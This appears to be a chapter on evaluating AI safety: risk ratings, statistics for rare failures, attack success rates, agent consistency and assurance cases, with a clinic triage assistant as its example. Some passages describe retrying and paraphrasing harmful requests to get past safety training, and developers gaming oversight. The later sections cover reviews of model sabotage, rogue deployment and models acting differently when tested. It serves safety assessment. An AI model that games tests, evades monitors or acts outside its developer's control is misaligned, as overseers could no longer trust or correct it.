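The easiest way to get a lower consequence rating is to state a narrow use. The developer could claim that the assistant only "suggests a reading order", while knowing that busy clinics will soon let it answer patients. FDA's rule that consequence is independent of the model's role helps less here than one might expect, because the rating depends on the question of interest, and the developer writes that question. For example, the developer could ask "Which message should a nurse read first?", which sounds much less serious than "Which patients need care today?"

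A stated limit should therefore count only if something enforces it. If the assistant is only meant to suggest an order, its software should be unable to send replies. If the developer excludes children, a filter must detect messages about children and pass them to a nurse, and someone has to test the filter. Srivastava requires that limits on a system's authority work outside the model, so that a persuasive message can't override them. The AI Act makes a narrow description harder to defend because sales material counts towards the intended purpose. It also exempts some listed systems that do only narrow or preparatory tasks. Providers could easily word their descriptions to fit this exemption, but they must document their reasoning and can't use it for a system that profiles people.

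The other common route is a nominal human check. EASA warns that placing a person "in the loop" is not enough, and a team can catch some of the worst cases with simple arithmetic. If the clinics say a nurse reads all 1,000 messages but budget two hours a day for it, the nurse has about seven seconds per message. Srivastava goes further and gives a human check no credit until someone has measured it with planted errors at a realistic workload. A reviewer who cannot block or reverse an action does not count as oversight. For severe harms, the team's own measurement of its reviewers does not count either.

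Developers may also add a second automated check and multiply the two failure rates. Suppose the assistant misses 5% of urgent messages, and a second model, which reads the ones the assistant marked routine, misses 10% of urgent messages in its own tests. If the two fail independently, both miss only 0.5% of urgent messages, or about one every ten days. But if the same messages confuse both models, the second might catch none of the assistant's misses, and the combined rate could be as high as 5%, or about one a day. Under ISO 26262, carmakers can meet one ASIL D requirement with two parts built to ASIL B, but only if they show that a single cause won't disable both. The clinics should require similar evidence that the checker won't fail on the same messages as the assistant, particularly if both are built on the same underlying model.

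These rules make gaming harder but don't eliminate it. Srivastava concedes that tests with planted errors are costly, that people can game them, and that gaming of the ratings themselves remains an open problem.

Abolishing the levels would probably be worse. If every use needed as much evidence as an aircraft's flight controls, nobody could afford a tool that suggests titles for meeting notes. If each organisation decided case by case, developers would still have an incentive to play down the stakes, and critics would have no written rule to hold them to. Taking the rating away from people who gain from a low one would help more. FDA reviewers discuss the risk rating with a company before it runs its tests, whereas AI companies mostly rate their own models. At the clinics, the developer and the manager who wants the savings should both have a say, but the senior nurse who would have to explain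 a missed emergency is a better person to assign the level.

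## Showing that severe failures are rare enough

Before letting the assistant answer routine messages alone, the clinics want strong evidence that it will almost never tell a patient with an emergency that they don't need care. The assistant gave no such reply in the developer's test, but a count of zero still has a margin of error, whose size depends on how many messages the test included.

### What a clean test rules out

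Suppose every urgent message has the same chance p of getting a dangerous reply, independently of the others. The chance that n urgent messages produce none is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which a clean test would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. (Srivastava's limits for the blocked refunds are a little higher because they use 2.5% in place of 5%.)

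With 1,000 urgent messages, the limit is 0.3%. The clinics receive 20 urgent messages a day, or 7,300 a year, so the clean test is compatible with up to about 22 dangerous replies a year. The true number may be zero, but an assistant that averaged 22 a year would pass this test one time in 20.

Suppose the clinics would accept a rate below 1 dangerous reply in 10,000 urgent messages, which is less than one a year. To support the claim that the rate is that low, they need about 30,000 urgent messages without a dangerous reply, or some four years of traffic. They need that many because a period without failures only rules out average rates above about three failures per period of that length. A year without a dangerous reply would rule out an average of more than about three a year, but not an average of one or two.

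A single failure raises the number of trials required by more than half. The upper limit on the failure rate is then the rate at which a test would produce one failure or none only 5% of the time.

| Dangerous replies in the test | Urgent messages needed to support "under 1 in 10,000" | Years of the clinics' traffic |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 4.1 |
| 1 | 47,400 | 6.5 |
| 2 | 63,000 | 8.6 |
| 3 | 77,500 | 10.6 |

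To have a fair chance of passing, the assistant also needs a true failure rate well below 1 in 10,000. At 1 in 20,000, it has only a 22% chance of getting through 30,000 messages without a failure. For an 80% chance, the rate would have to be about 1 in 134,000.

When a failure appears, the developer should fix the cause, but the repaired assistant is a new configured system. The earlier clean messages count towards the total only if the repair made nothing else worse. The developer also cannot keep adding messages until the limit falls below the threshold, because each extra check is another chance to pass by luck. The clinics should decide before the test how many messages it will include and how many failures they will tolerate.

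The formula also assumes that the trials are independent and that graders notice every failure. If the developer had written ten versions of each of 100 messages, the 1,000 results might provide little more evidence than 100 independent ones, and the limit would be closer to 3%. If graders recognised only 80% of dangerous replies, the limit would rise from 0.3% to 0.37%.

### More users and more attempts

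The expected number of failures is the failure rate multiplied by the *exposure*, the number of opportunities for a failure. At a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, the clinics would see a dangerous reply about every 16 months. A developer that sold the same assistant to 500 such groups of clinics would cause about one a day. The clinics and the developer could reasonably set different thresholds for the same system.

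Rare failures would do the most damage in large deployments, but they are also easiest to measure there because evidence accumulates faster. Those 500 groups would receive 30,000 urgent messages in three days. If they all ran the same version, had similar patients and kept nurses reading every reply, the developer could learn in a week what would take one group years.

If each attempt has a chance p of causing a failure, the chance of at least one failure in k independent attempts is

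1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A failure with a 1% chance per attempt has a 63% chance of happening at least once in 100 attempts. Ordinary patients aren't trying to get a dangerous reply, so the average rate is a fair guide for them. A low average rate offers little protection against an attacker, who can retry, change the wording and stop at the first success.

Whether 100 tries give an attacker a 63% chance of success depends on how the 1% is spread across requests. If 1% of requests always work and the rest never do, sending one request 100 times is no more likely to succeed than sending it once, although 100 different requests still give a 63% chance. Real models fall somewhere between this case and one where every request has a 1% chance of working on each try. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five small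 models without any trick to get round their safety training. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its likeliest next word, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When it could vary its answers and had 10,000 tries at each request, it answered 74% of them harmfully at least once. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

Rewording a request can matter even more than retrying it. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 innocent paraphrases of each request. For a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated chance of giving a harmful answer was about one in a million with the original wording, but 19% with the most effective paraphrase. Passing a test on one wording is therefore poor evidence that a model will respond safely to other wordings of the same request.

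### Attack success rates that don't compare

Testers usually summarise the results of attacks as an *attack success rate*, and readers compare these rates across models or methods. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that many of these comparisons are unsound, for three reasons.

Reported attack success rates may count different things. One comparison reported 89% for a new attack and 31% for an established one. The new attack collected 392 answers to each request and succeeded if the answer that a scoring program rated most harmful passed the final check. The established attack got only one answer per request. If each answer has a 1% chance of being harmful, 392 answers will include at least one harmful one 98% of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues sent a set of plain requests to Llama 2 7B 50 times each, with highly random settings,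 and got at least one harmful answer to 83% of them. In an earlier study of 17 elaborate attacks, the best scored 88% on that model and many scored below 60%.

The requests in a safety test may not be harmful. One set of 160 supposedly forbidden requests included one for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests in its political category, only one clearly broke the policy that the set was meant to reflect. A model that gives helpful answers to harmless requests like these will look unsafe.

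The judge, usually another model, may make different mistakes on different systems. If it catches a share t of the real successes and wrongly counts a share f of the failures, a true success rate α will appear as

recorded rate = t × α + f × (1 − α)

Suppose half of all attacks succeed against each of two systems, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. On the first system, the judge counts 90% of successful attacks and 30% of failed ones as successes, so testers record a success rate of 60%. On the second, it counts 76% of successful attacks and 16% of failed ones as successes, so they record 46%. The second system looks safer although the two are equally safe.

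False alarms also far outnumber rare failures, as they do among the assistant's own flags. Suppose a program screened replies to 30,000 urgent messages and wrongly flagged 1% of them. If 1 in 10,000 replies were dangerous, people would have to find about three dangerous replies among some 300 false alarms.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

A system that succeeds 90% of the time on each independent try will almost always succeed at least once in five tries, but it will succeed in all five only 59% of the time. Reporting the best of several tries is right for a test of dangerous capabilities, because an attacker needs only one success. The same practice is misleading in an advertisement for a medical assistant, since a patient needs the assistant to be right on the occasion that matters.

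Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, give the Princeton group's full results. The published version covers 15 models, one more than Princeton University's comment to NIST. Each model attempted 165 general research tasks and 26 customer-service tasks five times. For each task, the researchers calculated a consistency score from the share of runs that succeeded, p̂:

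consistency = (2p̂ − 1)²

An agent gets a consistency score of 1 if it succeeds in all five runs or fails in all five. Four successes give a score of 0.36, and three give 0.04. Average consistency across tasks was low for every model, even though the researchers had turned off deliberate randomness wherever the model allowed it. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a task. Most models handled broken tools well, but many did worse when the same instruction was reworded.

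Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the customer-service benchmark's original 50 tasks in this category, because an earlier review had found errors, such as wrong answer keys, in the other 24. Errors this common would make it impossible to measure rare failures. Even with one wrong label in 1,000, wrong labels would outnumber real failures ten to one if the true failure rate were 1 in 10,000.

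In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested consistency on much easier material. Their benchmark has 136 simple tasks, such as counting the mugs in a picture, each in four versions. They ran every version six times and calculated how often a model would get all four versions right four times in a row, or 16 correct answers out of 16.

| | Right on one try | Right at least once in 16 | Right all 16 times |
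|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 100% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 100% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 100% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 100% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 99.3% | 63.0% |

If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors were spread evenly and independently over all its tries, it would answer a question correctly on all 16 tries only 70% of the time. It does better because it tends to fail on the same questions every time. With four tries at a question, it gets at least one right 97.9% of the time, hardly more than with one try. GPT-6.2 Sol's errors vary more from run to run, so it falls further behind Astra at getting all 16 tries right than its score on one try would suggest.

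Running the developer's 1,000 urgent messages 30 times each would produce 30,000 results, but if the assistant's errors repeat as GPT-6.2 Astra's do, these would provide little more evidence than running each message once. The extra runs could reveal failures that happen only some of the time, but only new messages could reveal another kind of message that the assistant always gets wrong.

The figures aren't failure rates for ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of several earlier models had got wrong. They also counted refusals as failures, which lowered Claude Opus 5.5's score by 4.4 points. A clinic that passed refused messages to a nurse might count them differently. The benchmark also doesn't show that people are more consistent than models, since individual people answered 90.8% of the original versions correctly and nobody tested them 16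 times. Still, a model that makes at least one mistake in 16 easy questions 8% of the time fails far more often than 1 time in 10,000, so we can't assume a rate that low just because a task looks simple.

### How far testing can go

Some engineering targets are far too strict to verify by testing. Rabanser and colleagues cite the American aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, which is stricter than most integrity levels for industrial systems. By the rule above, a test would need about three billion flight hours without a catastrophic error, which would take one aircraft flying nonstop some 340,000 years.

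In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini showed that if a system has run for some time without failing, and there is no other evidence about it, the chance that it will run for the same time again without failing is only about even. A thousand hours without failure are therefore almost no evidence that it will run for a billion. They concluded that other evidence, such as experience with similar software and the use of several independently written versions, couldn't close so large a gap. They accepted that engineers might build a system that reliable, but argued that nobody could know beforehand that it was.

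Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, applied the same arithmetic to automated cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American drivers then caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that an automated car was no worse, a company would have to drive it 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to drive that far. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so showing the same for injuries would take only 3.9 million miles without an injury.

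Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, has now driven almost as far as Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles. In *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (2026), Loupia reports that the company counted 841 fewer injury crashes over 271 million driverless miles than human drivers would have had. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) puts the reduction at 82%. Together, these figures imply that Waymo had about 185 injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,025.

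With counts that large, chance variation in Waymo's own crash count could shift the 82% by only two or three points. Any serious error would have to come from the comparison with human drivers. Waymo did the analysis itself, and it depends on an estimate of how often people would crash on the same streets, including crashes they never report. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, complains that crash data on automated vehicles are much harder to sort through than data on human drivers. But an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) also found fewer crashes for Waymo, with 1.28 per million miles compared with 4.06 for human drivers over roughly 50 million miles, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Errors in the comparison might well change the size of the benefit,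 but they would have to be very large to eliminate it. There is good evidence that Waymo's cars have been in far fewer injury crashes than human drivers in the places where they operate.

The evidence on deaths is much weaker. At the rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over 271 million miles. Even if Waymo's cars had been in no fatal crashes, the upper limit on their death rate would be 1.1 per 100 million miles, about the same as the human average. With two deaths, the limit would be 2.3, or twice the average. Waymo would need about 1.4 billion miles without a fatal crash to show that its death rate was only a fifth of the human one. The human average is also an imperfect standard, since it includes fast rural roads that city taxis rarely use.

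Waymo's figures for severe crashes provide limited evidence about deaths. The company also reports 95% fewer serious crashes (Carscoops, *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes*, 2026), but its category, "serious injury or worse", combines deaths with serious injuries. Most fatal crashes probably have the same causes as crashes that seriously injure people, so a large fall in the combined figure makes a fall in deaths likely. That inference would fail if driverless cars had a fault that seldom hurt anyone but usually killed when it did.

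Waymo's record is consistent with Kalra and Paddock's argument that companies couldn't prove safety by test driving before they put cars on sale, because Waymo collected much of its evidence while carrying passengers. Its miles also span many software versions, so they support a claim about the service over several years better than a claim about the current version.

### Getting by with fewer trials

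The clinics can't wait four years, and the developer will have replaced the model long before then. Several methods need fewer trials, but each relies on an assumption that the test can't fully check.

*Stress tests* concentrate on cases where failure is more likely. For the clinics, these are the urgent messages that the assistant misses, because only those can get a dangerous reply. None of the 50 missed messages in the developer's test got one, which is compatible with a rate of dangerous replies of up to 5.8% among missed messages. If the assistant misses 5% of urgent messages, an overall rate under 1 in 10,000 requires a rate under 1 in 500 among the missed ones. About 1,500 missed messages with no dangerous replies would support that.

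Stress tests are better at finding dangerous replies than at proving that they are rare. Nurses could write 30 variations on each of the 50 known misses instead of waiting for 30,000 urgent messages to arrive. This would take a twentieth as many messages, but it assumes that future misses will resemble these 50. The variations also aren't independent, so the true limit would be higher than the formula suggests.

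*Importance sampling* makes failures more common by a known amount and then corrects for it. Angell and colleagues changed a model's internal activity to make harmful answers more likely, collected k answers from the altered model, and weighted each one:

estimated rate = (1/k) Σ [p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)] × h(xᵢ)

Here p(xᵢ) is the chance that the original model would write answer xᵢ, q(xᵢ) is the chance that the altered model would, and h(xᵢ) is 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 if it isn't. If the altered model is 1,000 times as likely as the original to write a particular harmful answer, each appearance of that answer counts as a thousandth of a failure. The method matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and could estimate failure rates of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers.

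Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, went much further by retraining the altered model's weights. They tested the method on more than 300 events, some as rare as one in a billion, whose true rates they could establish separately. For one family of events rarer than one in 10 million, it was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even including the computation used for training. With 128 answers per estimate, 95% of estimates for such events were typically within a factor of about 16 of the truth. That is imprecise but would be enough to distinguish one in 10 million from one in 10,000.

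Importance sampling assumes the altered model fails in all the important ways the original does. An assistant might dismiss an emergency either by calling the symptom harmless or by inventing a doctor's note that ruled out anything serious. If the altered model mostly called symptoms harmless, the sample might contain no invented notes, and the estimate would usually be too low without any warning sign. The method also requires access to the model's weights and a judge that can detect harm. It has worked so far on small models answering fixed prompts, so it doesn't account for the many ways patients might word a message.

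*Extrapolation* starts from the worst cases in a test. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated each query's chance of producing a bad answer, rather than recording whether it did so in one attempt. They took the ten queries with the highest chances and converted each chance p to a score, −log(−log p). When they plotted these scores against the logarithm of the share of queries that scored higher, the points fell roughly on a straight line. Extending the line gives a forecast of how likely the worst query in a much larger set is to produce a bad answer.

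When researchers used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse came within a factor of ten of the truth. Across their tests of this kind, the forecasts underestimated the risk about a third of the time. Most of these tests measured the chance that the model would produce one specific harmful sentence, which is easy to calculate but only a stand-in for harmful answers in general. The forecasts were still fairly accurate in a smaller check that sampled whole answers.

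The clinics could ask the developer to run each of its 1,000 urgent messages 100 times and extend the line to the 7,300 they receive in a year. If fewer than ten messages got a dangerous reply, the developer would need more runs to fit a line. Extrapolation assumes that future messages come from the same source as the tested ones and that the line stays straight beyond the data. Jones and colleagues did not test it against attackers who adapt or when the kind of query changes. A new kind of message, such as a photograph with no text, could fail far more often than the line predicts.

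*Bayesian* methods add earlier evidence to the new test. One convenient way is to express what people already believe as a number b of imaginary clean messages. After n real ones, the 95% upper limit becomes

1 − 0.05^(1/(b + n)) ≈ 3/(b + n)

Suppose the previous version of the assistant handled 20,000 urgent messages without a dangerous reply. If the clinics count all of them, they need 10,000 more from the new version. If they count half, because the update may have changed something, they need 20,000 more.

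This approach assumes that the old evidence still applies, and the formula shows how much the result depends on that assumption. To support "under 1 in 10,000" with only the developer's 1,000 urgent messages, the clinics would have to start out as confident as if they had already seen 29,000 clean messages, so about 97% of their confidence would come from before the test. Littlewood and Strigini objected to justifying extreme reliability this way, because a short test can only convince people who are already nearly certain. The approach is more reasonable when the earlier evidence is real, recent and about nearly the same system. Even then, counting failures can't show that an update left the dangerous cases unchanged, so the clinics need a separate argument for that.

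## Arguing a high-consequence claim and having it checked

The clinics would accept a rate below 1 dangerous reply in 10,000 urgent messages, but showing that the rate is that low by counting failures would take about four years. To decide sooner, they have to combine their test results with other evidence, such as what the software makes impossible, and explain why the combined evidence shows that the rate is low enough.

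Engineers call such an explanation an *assurance case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a specific claim holds for a specific system in a specific setting. *Assurance* is the justified confidence people gain if the argument and evidence hold up when checked. A *safety case* is an assurance case about safety. After an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988, Britain began requiring safety cases for offshore oil and gas platforms in the 1990s. The operator has to explain why its platform is safe, and the regulator decides whether to accept the explanation.

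### A small case for the clinics

The developer's test put the assistant's miss rate at 5% and the rate of dangerous replies among missed messages at no more than about 5.8%. Multiplying the two gives 0.29%, or about 1 in 345, 29 times the rate the clinics would accept.

A change in design can close this gap faster than more testing. Suppose the clinics stop the assistant from writing its own replies. It can only choose from 40 replies that nurses have written, such as "Your repeat prescription will be ready tomorrow", and ordinary software outside the model blocks anything else. The clinics can test the block directly by making the assistant try to send dangerous replies. If the software stops all of 86 attempts, it probably lets through no more than 3.4%, and

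0.05 × 0.058 × 0.034 ≈ 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000

This leaves no margin for error, even though the 5% is an estimate and each of the other two figures has a 5% chance of being too low. But forced attempts take little effort to run, and 200 of them without a failure would lower the product to about 1 in 23,000.

The top claim might then be: "During a six-month trial, fewer than 1 in 10,000 urgent messages will get an automatic reply telling the patient that no care is needed, and a nurse will read flagged messages within an hour." The setting is this version of the assistant with its prompts and list of replies, answering written messages from the clinics' existing patients during opening hours. Four sub-claims support the top claim:

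| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumption | A change that breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant seldom marks urgent messages as routine | A replay of the clinics' own messages | Future messages resemble last month's | The clinics start accepting photographs |
| It cannot send a reply that isn't on the list | 200 forced attempts and an engineer's inspection of the code | It has no other way to write to patients | An update lets it send text messages |
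| No reply on the list tells patients they need no care | Nurses' review of all 40 replies, and a test of how patients read them | Other patients read them the same way | Someone adds a reply or translates the list |
| Flagged messages reach a nurse within an hour | End-to-end tests on ordinary working days | A nurse is on duty | The clinics switch the assistant on at night |

An assurance case should also include the best arguments against it. One argument against this case is that a true reply, harmless in itself, might reassure someone who needs urgent care. For example, a patient might ask for a blood test result and mention chest pain in the last line. The assistant answers, "Your blood test was normal," and the patient goes to bed. The clinics could make every reply include a line about symptoms that need an ambulance, then test whether people notice it. If they don't, the objection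 stays in the case, and whoever approves the trial has to decide whether to accept the risk.

The case also leaves out the delay for patients whose urgent messages the assistant misses. The assistant will still miss about one such message a day. The list of replies only keeps the assistant from making the delay worse by giving bad advice.

The last row of the table shows that even a cautious response can depend on the setting. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of methods for making robots safe, warns that no single response is safe everywhere. For example, stopping when something goes wrong can be dangerous if the robot is balancing or carrying a load. Similarly, passing a difficult message to a nurse is a good safeguard at noon but not at two in the morning.

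### Three ways to argue that an AI system is safe

*Safety Cases* (2024), by Joshua Clymer and colleagues, describes four ways a developer can argue that an AI system is safe. The developer can argue that the system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that controls would prevent it from causing one, or that it behaves well even though it could do harm. The fourth argument, for much more powerful systems, is that trustworthy AI advisers have judged the system safe.

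An argument from *inability* is usually the easiest to check, because testers can look for the capability directly. It also holds regardless of the system's tendencies. But it depends on the tools and computing power the system has in deployment, its users' skill, and whether anyone can retrain it or combine it with other systems. The clinics' assistant can't invent medical advice while it is limited to choosing from 40 replies, but this argument fails once someone lets it write free text. For leading models, the argument weakens with each more capable release.

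An argument from *containment* is that the system could do harm but safeguards will prevent it. It depends on whether the safeguards cover everything the system can do, and whether somebody will respond to an alarm in time. Monitoring that finds a problem the next morning may be enough for a change to a document, which staff can undo, but not for a reply that a patient has already read.

An argument from *reliable behaviour* relies on the system not doing harm even when it could. Its strength depends on how closely the tested situations resemble those that will arise in use, including the rare ones. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes three sources of evidence: fixed tests, monitoring during training and deployment, and audits in which people try to provoke bad behaviour. OpenAI acknowledges that each has shortcomings. Reliable behaviour is the hardest of the three arguments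 to support, partly because a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it.

### From proposals to real cases

Anthropic piloted such an argument on its own models in October 2025. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that there was a very low but not fully negligible risk of the models acting on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe. Anthropic published the report with an internal review and an external review by METR, a research organisation that evaluates advanced AI. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed with the conclusion. The report covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 but also claimed to apply to future models within a stated scope, so readers had to check whether each new model fell inside that scope.

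METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot assessment of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR assessed the risk of a "rogue deployment", in which agents run outside their developer's control. Employees often give these agents more access than customers do, so a safety case that covered only the public product would miss much of the risk.

Anthropic's 186-page *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is far more elaborate. Its section on misalignment (tendencies that differ from what the developer intended) mostly covers Mythos 5, which took most of the unsanctioned actions in AISI's July tests, and a model Anthropic calls "Model 2".

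The section uses all three kinds of argument. Anthropic claims that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning abilities to do harm without anyone noticing. It then claims that known misalignment should cause little harm, that severe hidden misalignment across all contexts is very unlikely, and that the expected harm from severe misalignment confined to particular contexts is also low. It claims that safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from most of the remaining misalignment. Finally, it claims that it has considered enough ways harm could occur and that there is little risk that someone deliberately engineered a misaligned model.

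Facts about deployment appear throughout the part on safeguards. Anthropic treats internal use separately from customer use, and reversible threats separately from irreversible ones. If a team gave an internal agent permission to make irreversible changes, evidence about reversible threats would no longer cover everything the agent could do, even if the model stayed the same.

The report also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment, which resembles Clymer's fourth kind of argument. Claude may well find mistakes in the reasoning, but its judgment of its own safety is weak evidence because it belongs to the model family being assessed.

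### METR's review of the misalignment argument

Anthropic's overall claim was that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July 2026. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this claim for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight.

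The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic's conclusion was right, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities rather than on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

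A conclusion can therefore survive even when a reviewer rejects much of the argument for it. The reason is easiest to see if we write the risk as a product:

risk = P(able to cause a catastrophe) × P(tries to, if able) × P(safeguards fail, if it tries)

Suppose there is a 1% chance that a model is able to cause a catastrophe. A reviewer who gives no credit for the model's behaviour or for the safeguards sets both of the other factors to 1, and the risk is still at most 1%. Now suppose the chance is 40% for the next model. The same reasoning now gives a limit of 40%, even though nobody has found anything wrong with the new model. (METR gave no such figures.)

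For a more capable successor, Anthropic would have to bring that limit down with better evidence about behaviour or safeguards, the parts of the argument that METR found weak. It couldn't reuse METR's agreement, which depended mainly on a limitation the successor may not have. Reviewers can help by stating which part of an argument persuaded them. If the clinics' reviewer approves the assistant mainly because of the list of replies, the clinics should not remove the list just because a new version sorts messages better.

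METR had already raised similar doubts. In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 and disagreed mainly about how likely the alignment assessment was to detect a problem. In May, METR (2026) found that another Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion about AI that automates research and development. Anthropic prepared changes, and METR published an updated review in anticipation of them.

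The August report's section on automated research got a similar verdict to its section on misalignment. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. This disagreement matters because an early warning is supposed to come before the risk is high.

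### Access and independence

A safety case reviewer needs enough access to find problems and enough independence to report them. METR's two autumn reviews had different limitations. For the October review of misalignment, Anthropic gave METR only its internal report and had the right to veto publication or remove any part, though it did neither. Jurkovic and colleagues made minor changes after the company's comments but didn't change their conclusions.

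On 15 October, Anthropic announced a much closer arrangement with METR. According to Akinai (2026), writing for the Japanese news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun, six METR staff received company computers, desks, and nearly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's risk team. Anthropic also gave up any veto over publication of their risk analysis.

METR saw more evidence when it had more access, but could publish a smaller share of it. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other AI developers. METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions freely, and it listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. But much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's judgement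 as well as its honesty.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also thinks METR has too few people, and Anthropic can revoke its access at any time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom governments place inside banks, but a bank cannot remove its supervisors.

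Gyges is right that METR can publish a criticism but has no authority to stop a release. The evidence that these ties have softened its findings is weaker, since METR called a central part of Anthropic's report far from adequate while Anthropic could still veto the review.

Brundage and colleagues propose four *AI Assurance Levels* (AALs) so that readers can tell how thorough an audit was:

| Level | Access and reliance on the company | What auditors can assess | Status in January 2026 |
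|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Auditors rely heavily on information the company provides | Mainly the properties of a particular system | The best of current practice, and the proposed baseline for all frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements | Risks across the company as well | A near-term goal for the leading companies |
| AAL-3 | Auditors take fewer of the company's assumptions for granted | The full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | Not yet feasible |
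| AAL-4 | Enough access and checking to detect a company that is trying to deceive | All of that, with major deception ruled out | Not yet feasible |

Audits also get longer, from a limited period at AAL-1 to years of continuous checking at the higher levels. Depending on the audit, auditors can examine a model's internal workings, training processes and records of decisions, and interview staff. They might view the most sensitive material only on the company's premises, or receive an AI-written summary of it.

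These levels grade confidence in an audit, not how dangerous a system is. A harmless tool for suggesting meeting titles could in principle get an AAL-4 audit, and a model that could help build weapons might get only an AAL-1 audit. Auditors working at the highest level could also conclude, with great confidence, that a system is unsafe. The AALs differ from the risk tiers that determine whether a system needs a safety case.

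METR's October review, which relied on a single company document, was probably no higher than AAL-1. METR had access closer to AAL-2 for its November work, though that work covered one area of risk rather than the whole company.

### The White House accord

Outside auditors may soon become normal at the largest American AI companies. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

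The accord had no deadlines until December, when the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026) lists them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December, each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

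The pledges remain voluntary, and Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The dated commitments also don't set a minimum level of access or require the auditors to publish anything. Each company can hire its auditor a month before its minimum standards have to exist, so some auditors may start work with little to audit against. An early start could be useful if the auditors help make the standards stricter. But a company could also easily meet every deadline with an audit below AAL-1.

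### Objections to assurance cases

The most serious objection to safety cases is confirmation bias. A developer writes a safety case to get approval, so it has an incentive to look for evidence that the system is safe. In 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board, even though the aircraft type already had a safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led an independent review, found in 2009 that the people preparing the case had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for 30 years. They had treated the case as paperwork and missed the danger.

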